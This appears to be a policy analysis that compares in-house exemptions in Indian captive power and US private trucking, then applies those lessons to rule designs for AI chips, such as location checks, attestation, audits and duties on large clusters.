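Large electricity customers in India pay relatively high rates so that poorer customers can pay less. When a factory stops buying from its local distribution company and gets its power from an independent generator, the distributor loses that contribution but still has to pay for the equipment it built to serve the factory. India's Supreme Court explained in *Dakshin Gujarat Vij Company Limited v. Gayatri Shakti Paper and Board Limited* (Khanna, 2023) that a surcharge on the factory compensates the distributor for both.

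In India, a factory that generates its own power in a "captive plant", as the law calls it, does not owe the surcharge. If it moves the power over the distributor's wires, it pays only for using them. The government's 2005 electricity policy gave several reasons for this exemption, including cheaper and more reliable power and more industrial jobs. The policy also let companies share a plant, mainly so that small and medium-sized ones could afford to take part.

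Under rules from 2005, a plant qualified for the exemption as a company's own only if its users owned at least 26% of it and consumed at least 51% of its electricity over a year. If they consumed less than 51%, the law treated the plant's entire output as an ordinary sale.

Developers then built businesses around those numbers. AZB & Partners (2024), an Indian law firm, describes the usual arrangement, known as "group captive". A developer builds a plant, allots at least 26% of the shares to large customers and sells them the power as if they were generating it themselves. Business Standard says the structure is meant to avoid the surcharge. Some developers issued cheap shares that met the percentage without representing a matching part of the capital. In a draft quoted in Business Standard's *Govt likely to modify captive power equity structure*, the Ministry of Power said companies were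 misusing the rule this way.

Even a customer that genuinely owned the required 26% of a plant's equity could pay for only a small part of the plant. In 2018 the ministry proposed a stricter definition of ownership and gave the example of a plant that costs 1 billion rupees. In the example, lenders provide 70% of the money, which leaves 300 million rupees of equity. The user has to hold 26% of that, or 78 million rupees, so it could legally count as its own supplier by paying less than 8% of the plant's cost.

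Prayas (Energy Group)'s *Comments and Suggestions for the Draft Amendment* (2018) refers to the spread of captive power plants and a rise in group captive plants. It is unclear how much of that growth the surcharge caused, because companies also built their own plants to avoid unreliable supply.

Khanna called the abuse of small shareholdings "gaming", and approved a set of examples that a distributor's lawyer had supplied. In one of them, two users together meet both thresholds exactly:

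| User | Share of ownership | Share of electricity consumed | Consumption for each 1% owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 30% | 30% |
| B | 25% | 21% | 0.84% |
| Together | 26% | 51% | 1.96% |

User A has a 1% stake but takes nearly a third of the power. To prevent this, the rules required members of a group to consume electricity in proportion to their ownership, within 10%. The court calculated the minimum by dividing the 51% consumption threshold by the 26% ownership threshold, which gives 1.96% of the electricity for each 1% of ownership, or 1.76% after the allowance. User B consumes too little for its 25% stake, so that stake doesn't count. Only A's 1% remains, far below the required 26%, so neither user qualifies.

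Establishing even this much took more than a decade. In 2009 India's electricity tribunal held that the proportionality rule applied to a plant owned by a special-purpose company, the form that most group schemes take. In 2021 the same tribunal held the opposite, and also decided that officials should check users' 26% stake only on the last day of the financial year. The Supreme Court overruled both parts of the 2021 decision in October 2023 and required users to hold the 26% all year. Some of the appeals it decided dated from 2009.

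The distribution companies pressed for tighter limits because they lost revenue whenever a customer qualified. MSEDCL's *Comments on proposed amendments in Electricity Rules* (2018), from Maharashtra's state distributor, accepted the exemption but objected to nearly every way of widening it. MSEDCL wanted to cut the permitted variation in consumption to 5% and to stop counting power used by subsidiaries, which could draw a large share without investing anything. It also wanted users to pay the surcharge until a regulator had certified their plant, and then get a refund. Otherwise, it argued, users who lost their status would go to court and delay payment for years. It cited Sai Wardha Power, which had been litigating since 2011–12.

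REConnect Energy, which sells services to renewable generators, defended group schemes by arguing that many states also misused their power to set the surcharge. A power plant lasts 20 to 25 years, so a sudden increase could ruin a project that had looked sound when its customers signed up. On this view, the group structure protected investors, and stricter equity rules would mean less renewable energy.

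India's government has since changed the rules, mostly in users' favour. The Ministry of Power's *Electricity (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026) keep the 26% and 51% thresholds but treat a parent company and all its subsidiaries as a single user. Users who file a declaration no longer pay the surcharge while officials check their status. If the plant then fails the check, they owe the surcharge with interest. The ministry justified the changes by citing the need to reduce litigation and the higher price of industrial electricity in India than in China, Vietnam and Indonesia.

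The new rules still deal with token shareholders, but less harshly. In the example above, the plant would now qualify and B would owe nothing. A would pay the surcharge on about 28 of the 30 percentage points it consumed, because its 1% stake entitles it to only about 2. A user that holds 26% or more by itself is exempt from the proportionality rule.

Disputes continue. In August 2025 the distributor in the state of Jharkhand demanded surcharges of 1.77 billion rupees from one company and 1.08 billion from another, roughly $30 million in all. The group Energy Watchdog had alleged that one company was using power from the other's captive plant without meeting the ownership and consumption tests. A year later, the Supreme Court was still dealing with an objection that the group had no right to bring its case (Narasimha 2026, *M/S Amalgam Steels And Power Ltd vs Energy Watchdog*).

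### Company trucks before deregulation

From 1935 the US Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) decided which trucking companies could haul other people's goods between states and oversaw their rates. A company that carried its own goods in its own trucks had to follow only safety rules. The U.S. Supreme Court explained this split in *United States v. Drum* (1962). Congress wanted a stable trucking industry that most shippers could rely on, but it also respected a shipper's interest in providing its own transport. It knew that for-hire truckers already faced competition from private fleets.

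Some truckers disguised for-hire work as private hauling. In a "buy-sell" scheme, the trucker bought the cargo at the start of a trip and sold it to the real customer at the end, so on paper the trucker was hauling its own property. In 1958 Congress restricted these schemes by requiring that private hauling serve a primary business other than transportation.

Leasing was harder to classify. In the *Drum* case, a maker of cheap furniture in Oklahoma had run its own truck fleet until 1952. The company found that its drivers were embezzling money through the credit it gave them for fuel and repairs, and it thought its trucks had too many accidents. It therefore began leasing tractors (the front units that pull the trailers) from the drivers for long trips.

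The company still controlled the routes and the loading, and it treated the drivers as employees for tax purposes. But it paid only 10 or 11 cents a mile for the tractor, plus a few cents for driving it, and guaranteed no minimum. The drivers paid for fuel and repairs and bore the loss if a tractor was wrecked or stood idle.

The ICC ruled that 11 of these drivers were really for-hire carriers and needed permits. A lower court disagreed because the company controlled the trucks. The Supreme Court sided with the ICC in January 1962. It held that control did not settle the question, because financial risk is also one of the main burdens of running trucks and the company had passed much of that risk to its drivers. Two justices dissented, and two who joined the majority described the case as marginal.

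For-hire truckers wanted the boundary enforced because they were worried about losing freight to unlicensed competitors, and a section of their trade association appealed alongside the government. The drivers said that no licensed carrier could or would provide the service the furniture company needed. If that was true, the company was avoiding an unsuitable service as well as a regulated price.

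Disputes continued after the ruling. In *Keller Industries, Inc*, Brown (1971), a federal appeals judge, called the distinction between private and for-hire trucking one of the most frequently litigated questions in transportation law. Later in the decade GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, wrote that the line was "not easy to draw". It quoted a House report on the legal use of independent truckers. A company could use one only if the trucker leased it the rig and joined its payroll, and in some cases the company also took title to the truck.

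There is less evidence about how far the exemption expanded private fleets. Sequin's *The Transportation of New Motor Vehicles*, a thesis on a different subject, mentions in passing that much had been written about the "mushrooming" of private carriers. Economic theory predicts some growth, because limits on entry tend to keep for-hire rates high. Better highways and cheaper trucks would also have encouraged companies to run their own fleets, so growth alone would not show how much regulation had contributed.

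The unequal treatment ended when the government removed most of the regulatory burden from for-hire truckers. According to the National Academies, deregulation in the 1970s and 1980s reshaped trucking and made it highly competitive. Private fleets also gained more freedom to do for-hire work. Kansas State University's *Private Trucking Regulation* summarizes later rules that let a private fleet charge to haul freight for companies its parent wholly owned. With permission, it could also carry other companies' goods on return trips that would otherwise be empty.

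### What carries over to chips

The clearest parallel is that the definition of "in-house" can be stretched. In India's power industry and in American trucking, a company could often qualify for the exemption by changing a contract, without changing who generated the power or drove the truck. Google already has leases and a joint venture that would raise the same problem for TPUs.

Neither of the usual ways of defining in-house production worked well. Because India set fixed percentages, developers knew exactly how many shares to hand out to qualify. The ICC looked at each arrangement as a whole, which was harder to game, but companies could not be sure of their status until somebody challenged it. India added its proportionality rule to stop the gaming, but this also led to years of litigation.

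A threshold like India's would be easy to meet for chips. Suppose a rule counted TPUs as in-house whenever Google held 26% of the company that owned them. If that company bought $1 billion of TPUs and borrowed 70% of the money, Google's stake would cost $78 million. A governance feature that added 5% to the price of the chips would cost $50 million. Google could expect to earn a return on its stake, whereas the $50 million would be lost, so restructuring the deal would probably be cheaper than adding the feature. The 70% and 26% figures are the Indian ministry's assumptions, while the $1 billion purchase and 5% price increase are invented.

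Companies that benefit from an exemption also defend it, and their case gets stronger as they invest. The Indian court justified the exemption partly by the money captive users had spent on their plants, and the ministry did the same in 2026. Google, Amazon and Microsoft could argue similarly after designing a generation or two of chips without the feature.

The government did not end up applying the full rule to in-house producers in any of the three industries. A court stopped the FDA, India made its exemption easier to use, and American truckers got parity through deregulation. These three cases were chosen for their resemblance to in-house chips and are a small, unrepresentative sample, but they suggest that Nvidia would be unwise to accept an exemption for TPUs in the hope that Congress would close it later.

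The laboratory case also shows a legal risk for regulators. The Chip Security Act would clearly cover TPUs sent abroad, so Commerce would have firm authority over them even if it started with lighter requirements. Its authority over rented computing is less certain because it long held that its regulations did not cover such services. A cloud company could challenge the November 2026 rule on remote access by arguing, as the laboratories did, that the agency was stretching a law about products to cover a service. Legislation explicitly authorizing the rule would largely remove that risk.

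### Where chips differ

Designing an AI accelerator is much harder than leasing 11 tractors or buying a few shares in a power plant. Any Indian factory with a large electricity bill could consider joining a group scheme. Few companies have a comparable option with chips, so an exemption is unlikely to lead many to start designing their own. Companies would be more likely to write new contracts around existing TPUs and Trainium chips.

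Enforcement should also be easier because there would be few large TPU deals. The ICC had to judge the arrangements of many shippers, whereas Commerce could examine each deal individually. But each would involve a company with far more money and better lawyers than an Oklahoma furniture maker.

The group provisions in India's exemption were meant to help small and medium-sized companies that could not build an efficient plant alone, although large customers benefited from them too. An exemption for captive chips would lack this distributional justification because it would directly benefit some of the largest companies in the world.

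The biggest difference is the purpose of the rule. India's surcharge protects distributors' finances, and American trucking regulation was meant to preserve a healthy for-hire industry. It made sense for the ICC to ask who bore the financial risk of a truck, because a shipper that avoided this risk was in effect buying a transport service. The same question would be misleading under a rule against chip smuggling. A bank may bear all the financial risk of TPUs that never leave Google's building, while Google may bear most of the risk for TPUs in a building it has never inspected. Control is much more relevant to smuggling, even though the Supreme Court found it insufficient for trucks.

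Mistakes are also harder to correct when a rule's purpose is security. India can accept a company's declaration first and check it later, because a company that turns out not to qualify can pay the surcharge with interest. If Commerce accepted an attestation and found a year later that the chips were in China, a late payment would not recover them.

Medical tests are the closest match for a rule about dangerous AI. A wrong result can harm a patient whether a manufacturer or the laboratory that ran the test made it. Likewise, the danger from a very large training run does not depend on who designed the chips. The laboratories won because of what Congress had written into law, which does not show that in-house tests were safer.

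## Which rule designs would treat merchant and captive chips alike?

The most neutral rule against smuggling would require every operator to prove that its chips are where they should be, by whatever method it chooses. A duty on whoever operates the largest clusters would work better for governing very large training runs. No single design does both jobs well. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of such designs, so judging them mostly means working out how each would operate.

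### The same feature on every powerful chip

The simplest rule would require a specific feature on every accelerator above a performance threshold, regardless of who made it or owns it. Chip designers would submit each new chip for testing before shipping any, and the regulator would check samples from later production. In the United States, this would require a broader law than the Chip Security Act, which doesn't cover chips inside the country.

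A rule requiring chips to have a meter that records large training runs passes both tests of neutrality. But a rule requiring a location check against smuggling fails the test of equal burden per unit of risk, because it burdens well-guarded chips too heavily for the risk they pose.

A rule's wording could also make it less neutral. If the rule described a part that Nvidia's chips already contain, Google and the startups would have to redesign their chips around it. O'Gara and colleagues warn against tailoring mechanisms too closely to today's most common chips, because cloud companies and AI developers are designing more of their own. A rule could avoid most of this problem by describing a function, such as signing a challenge with a key that the owner can't read.

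A startup would bear the full one-time cost, which was $2,000 per chip in the earlier example. The obvious way to get around the rule is to design chips just under the threshold and use more of them. An integrated cloud is probably best placed to do that, because it also designs the network and software that make many chips work as one.

### A duty that starts when a chip moves

A rule could instead apply to a chip only once it changes hands or crosses a border. The company sending it would then register the new holder and turn on a location check. This matches the smuggling risk fairly closely, since the known schemes relied on sales and shipments.

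Whether a rule applies when a chip is sold or when it crosses a border affects whether it treats merchant and captive chips alike. Suppose Google buys an Nvidia GPU and installs it in Iowa beside a TPU. A sale trigger would burden only the GPU, because the TPU was never sold, even though the same guards protect both. In practice, this would exempt captive chips. A border trigger, which the Chip Security Act mostly uses, would treat the two chips alike.

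If legislators wanted the duty to apply when a chip is sold, they could let it lapse once the chip reached an operator with proven custody. They would also have to define the trigger as a change in physical possession, or companwould lease chips instead of selling them. A duty that applies when a chip crosses a border would miss customers abroad who rent chips remotely.

A startup sells all its chips, so a sale trigger would cost it about as much as a universal rule. A border trigger would spare a startup that sold only at home. But hardware features can't be added at the border, so designers would have to build them into any chip they might later export. Huizenga's amendment could create this pressure, because it lets Commerce require enhanced mechanisms "at the time the product is exported". For example, a TPU that Google had used in Iowa for two years might need these mechanisms before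 Google could move it to Finland.

### One required result, with a choice of methods

Under the third design, the government would state what an operator has to prove and leave the method open. A hyperscaler, a neocloud and a bank could each use location checks, inspections or something else, provided the proof was equally good. A company with secure buildings and careful records would spend less on compliance than a careless one, so lower-risk operators would tend to bear a smaller burden. A chip startup could avoid changing its chips by relying on inspections of its customers' sites.

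The Chip Security Act resembles this design because it accepts several kinds of mechanism. But it requires "significant confidence" only of mechanisms it doesn't name. A neutral version would apply that standard to attestations too.

Commentators disagree about who would choose the method. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, says the bill would let companies decide. Rehman thinks it gives the decision to Commerce. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, points out that it mandates no specific technology, which is true on either reading. The June 2026 text supports Rehman, though Commerce could still leave the choice to companies in its rule. If Commerce assigned a method to each company, neutrality would depend on those assignments.

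The most useful standard for acceptable methods comes from *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 CSET paper by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. They judge a method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. A regulator should be able to check the result, a smuggler should find it hard to fake, and the company should be able to repeat the process.

Feldgoise told Tavenner that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) should at first allow any method that meets all four criteria. CSET judges that only physical inspections and timing checks currently meet them. The other methods it reviewed fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. After a testing period, CSET suggests, BIS could either mandate the most suitable method or keep the choice open.

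This weakens the case for attestation as a separate route, because an attestation is only as good as the evidence behind it. To meet CSET's criteria, Google would need location checks or an inspector's report to support a statement about its TPUs in Finland. Attestation would then be a way to report those results, and it would save Google very little.

Rules could reasonably be less strict with low-risk operators. Avellar argues that a mechanism can be valuable even if smugglers can evade it, as long as evading it costs them more. Because inspections are labor-intensive, Avellar would use location checks for initial detection and reserve inspections mainly for high-risk exports. This supports fewer or smaller checks on a company with a good record. It gives less support for accepting a company's unsupported statement, because penalties for lying deter only companies that expect someone to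 check.

### What would make attestation neutral

Commerce would first have to publish its approval criteria. The bill requires "sufficiently secure control" from American companies and reliability from others, but defines neither. The criteria could cover how an operator records serial numbers, how quickly it reports a missing chip and what it does with faulty ones. Commerce could also set a deadline for deciding each application and explain any refusal. Without these steps, approval would tend to favor companies that already have regular contact with officials.

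Any operator that met the criteria should then be able to use the route, including neoclouds and foreign companies. American authorities can punish a company in New Jersey more easily than one in Kuala Lumpur, so Commerce could ask a foreign operator to accept unannounced inspections and post a bond that it would lose if it attested falsely. Those conditions would add a cost, but one related to enforcement. A careful Malaysian neocloud could meet them, whereas it can't change where its headquarters are.

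Commerce should also demand the same strength of evidence from everyone. One way would be for an auditor to choose chips at random from shipping records and have each one answer a cryptographic challenge on site. Prosecutors allege that dummy servers have already fooled inspectors who merely counted machines. The chance of catching a loss depends on how many chips are missing and what share the auditor checks:

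Chance of finding a loss = 1 − (1 − share of chips checked)^(number of chips missing)

Requiring the same evidence from every operator need not burden small ones heavily. If 100 chips are missing and the auditor checks 3% of the fleet, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is about 95%, whatever the fleet's size. The auditor would check 60 chips at a neocloud with 2,000 GPUs and 3,000 at a hyperscaler with 100,000 accelerators. If each check cost $50, a figure invented for illustration, both operators would pay an average of $1.50 per chip in the fleet, plus the auditor's travel.

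Avellar would let BIS or the exporting company carry out such checks, as well as independent auditors once an accreditation system exists. Nvidia says it will continue to visit customers' sites after shipment to confirm that its products are where they should be. If Commerce accepted audits by chip sellers, Nvidia could carry them out for its customers, but a startup might have no staff abroad to do the same.

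Requiring equal evidence for merchant and captive chips could mean extra checks on a cloud company that designs its own chips, because it also writes the firmware that reports on them. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers that time and record the chips' replies. It also wants a single entity to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after the chip is sold or transferred. CSET would accept BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties as that entity. Chip designers look like the least neutral choice, since Google would report on itself and Nvidia would track chips owned by customers it competes with, including Google.

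The same concern applies to Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, which will apparently be mandatory only for foreign neoclouds. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) says Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling. If Commerce accepted the tool for neoclouds and a signed letter for hyperscalers, it would make Nvidia's distinction between them government policy.

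A neutral rule would also set the same reporting interval for location checks and attestations. Under Huizenga's amendment, Commerce may require companies to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still in a permitted place, after allowing reasonable time for repairs. A weekly location check could trigger such a report in any week, while an annual attestation gives the operator only one occasion a year to report a problem.

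### A duty on large clusters

The fourth design would require anyone operating a cluster above a set size, whatever chips it contains, to register it, identify its main customers and report very large training runs. As Morrison Foerster describes it, the November 2026 rule on remote access already works partly like this, because it applies above a threshold of computing power.

For a rule about powerful AI models, this design passes both tests. Google would have the same duty for TPUs as for GPUs, and a university with a few hundred chips would have none.

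The operator and the user of a large cluster can be different companies. Amazon runs the Trainium chips in Project Rainier, but Anthropic decides what they compute. A workable rule would require the operator to report the cluster's size and who the customer is, and the customer to report the training runs. Otherwise each could say that the other had the information.

Chip startups would have no direct duty. But an operator that had to prove how much computing each run used might buy only chips with trustworthy meters. Startups would then have to pay to add meters or lose their largest potential customers. Captive and merchant chips would face the same pressure, except that a cloud company might be more lenient with its own design.

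The main way to evade the rule would be to split a cluster. Under a threshold equal to 760 H100s, 20 related companies with 700 each could control 14,000 without any of them exceeding the threshold. BIS's rule is meant to prevent this by counting linked data centers together. O'Gara and colleagues expect distributed training, in which several distant clusters work on one model, to make it harder to determine where a cluster ends. Hyperscalers would have the most opportunity to exploit this because they have many sites.

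Cluster duties would do little against smuggling, since a buyer of smuggled chips would not register the cluster. They would be only a partial solution for a treaty, because each country would also want to know that the other had no unregistered clusters.

### Relief for small vendors

Any of these designs could include help for startups. The government could pay for a shared reference design, a tested blueprint for the feature that any company could copy. It could also reimburse the one-time engineering cost or exempt companies that sell few chips. Huizenga's amendment requires Commerce to develop incentives for the whole industry to adopt chip security mechanisms and allows it to support related research, but includes no relief based on company size.

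Relief for the startup would technically break the rule that every chip gets the same treatment. The OECD's toolkit on competitive neutrality allows such differences when they promote competition. The startup's cost per chip is higher because its volume is small, not because its chips pose more risk.

If a shared design cut the one-time cost in the earlier example from $40 million to $10 million, the startup's cost per chip would fall from $2,000 to $500. If the government reimbursed half of that $10 million, the cost per chip would fall to $250, and the public would pay $5 million per startup. But several startups using the same blueprint could all be vulnerable to the same attack, whereas a variety of designs limits the damage from a successful attack, as O'Gara and colleagues point out.

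A volume exemption would cost the government nothing up front but would leave a larger loophole. If each small company could sell 20,000 chips as powerful as an H100, one company's exempt output would be about 26 times the remote access threshold, and smugglers would seek out those chips.

The exemption would also have to depend on a company's total size, not the volume of a particular chip. Microsoft's Maia chips were still few in late 2025, so a limit based on chip volume could give one of the world's richest companies a benefit meant for startups. A large company could also try to qualify by setting up a small subsidiary to design its chips. Direct payments for engineering costs raise the same problem but are easier to audit.

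### The five designs compared

The table separates the two triggers in the second design because they give different results.

| Design | Neutral under both tests? | Cost to a chip startup | Easiest way to game it | Purposes it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same feature on every powerful chip | Yes for training runs and treaties. For smuggling, it is too heavy on low-risk chips | High, at about $2,000 per chip in the example | Design chips just under the threshold | All three, if the features include both a location check and a meter |
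| Duty when a chip is sold | No, because it covers nearly every merchant chip and few captive ones | High if the feature needs new hardware | Lease chips instead of selling them | Smuggling |
| Duty when a chip crosses a border | Mostly, though it ignores differences in custody abroad | High for exporters if the feature needs new hardware | Keep the chips in one country and rent them out remotely | Smuggling |
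| One required result, with a choice of methods | Yes, if every operator has to meet the same standard of proof | Low, because inspections can replace new hardware | Persuade the regulator to accept weak evidence | Smuggling, unless the required result also covers use |
| Duty on operators of large clusters | Yes for training runs and treaties | Low, unless customers insist on built-in meters | Split the cluster between sites or companies | Training runs, and part of what a treaty needs |
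| Any of these plus relief for small vendors | The same as the underlying design, with a justified exception | Low, at $250–500 per chip in the example | Use a subsidiary or a new low-volume chip to qualify as small | The same as the underlying design, though a volume exemption weakens it |

A government with more than one purpose could combine designs. A rule that applies when chips cross a border, with a choice of compliance methods, would address smuggling, and a duty on domestic clusters would address large training runs. Neither rule would need to mention who designed a chip.

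### Paying for features on low-risk chips

The main objection to full parity is that it spends money where there is little to gain. In the earlier hypothetical, putting a $50 feature on a million captive chips would cost $50 million and guard against 1,000 diversions, a twentieth as many as on the same number of merchant chips. CSET gives the objection some support. It expects location verification to have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and thinks the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. If the method has limited benefit even for risky chips, it will have less for well-guarded ones.

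However, Google or Amazon would keep the money an exemption saved, so it would not go to better enforcement. The exemption would free only the regulator's time for riskier chips, and a regulator could save most of that time under a uniform rule by checking low-risk operators less often.

A stronger reply is that features are cheaper to include in the original design than to add after a company starts selling a chip. Google and Amazon used their chips in-house for years before deciding to sell them. O'Gara and colleagues note that significant changes to an accelerator could take several years to reach production, while chips without the features accumulate. At the recent pace of about 800,000 TPUs a quarter, a two-year redesign would leave about 6.4 million more TPUs without the features.

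The Nvidia firmware update that AI Frontiers describes suggests that a chipmaker loses little by waiting, but the update is possible only because the chip already has the necessary hardware. Some GPUs are too old to support Fleet Intelligence's signed reports, so Nvidia has to find another method for them or leave them out.

Whether to build a feature in early depends on how likely the company is to need it:

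Build it in early if: cost per chip now < chance of needing it × cost per chip of adding it later

Suppose secure key storage costs $5 to build into a chip, and adding an external device later costs $500. Building it in pays off if there is more than a 1% chance that the chip will need it. A full set of hardware features might cost $1,900 per chip, as estimated earlier. If adding them later cost $10,000, building them in would pay off only if the chance were above 19%. These costs are invented, apart from the $1,900, but they illustrate why the argument for early design is much stronger for small, basic parts than for expensive ones.

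The chance of an outside sale is clearly above 1% for TPUs and Trainium, because Google already sells TPUs and Amazon has announced plans to sell Trainium. The chance is harder to estimate for Maia. The argument also weakens with time, since old chips drop out of frontier use after about three or four years. Waiting would create a gap lasting several years, but it would eventually close.

A sensible compromise would be to require basic hardware, such as secure key storage, in every new accelerator but activate checks according to risk. A TPU that Google uses in Iowa would have the key storage but might never have to use it. If Google sold the chip to a bank or sent it to Finland, the location check would start without a redesign. Some buyers might distrust a dormant feature, as Beijing's reaction to the H20 suggests, so the rule would have to publicly specify what the hardware can do and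 who can activate it. The Chip Security Act doesn't direct Commerce to require physical changes for location checks, so Congress would probably have to authorize the hardware requirement separately.
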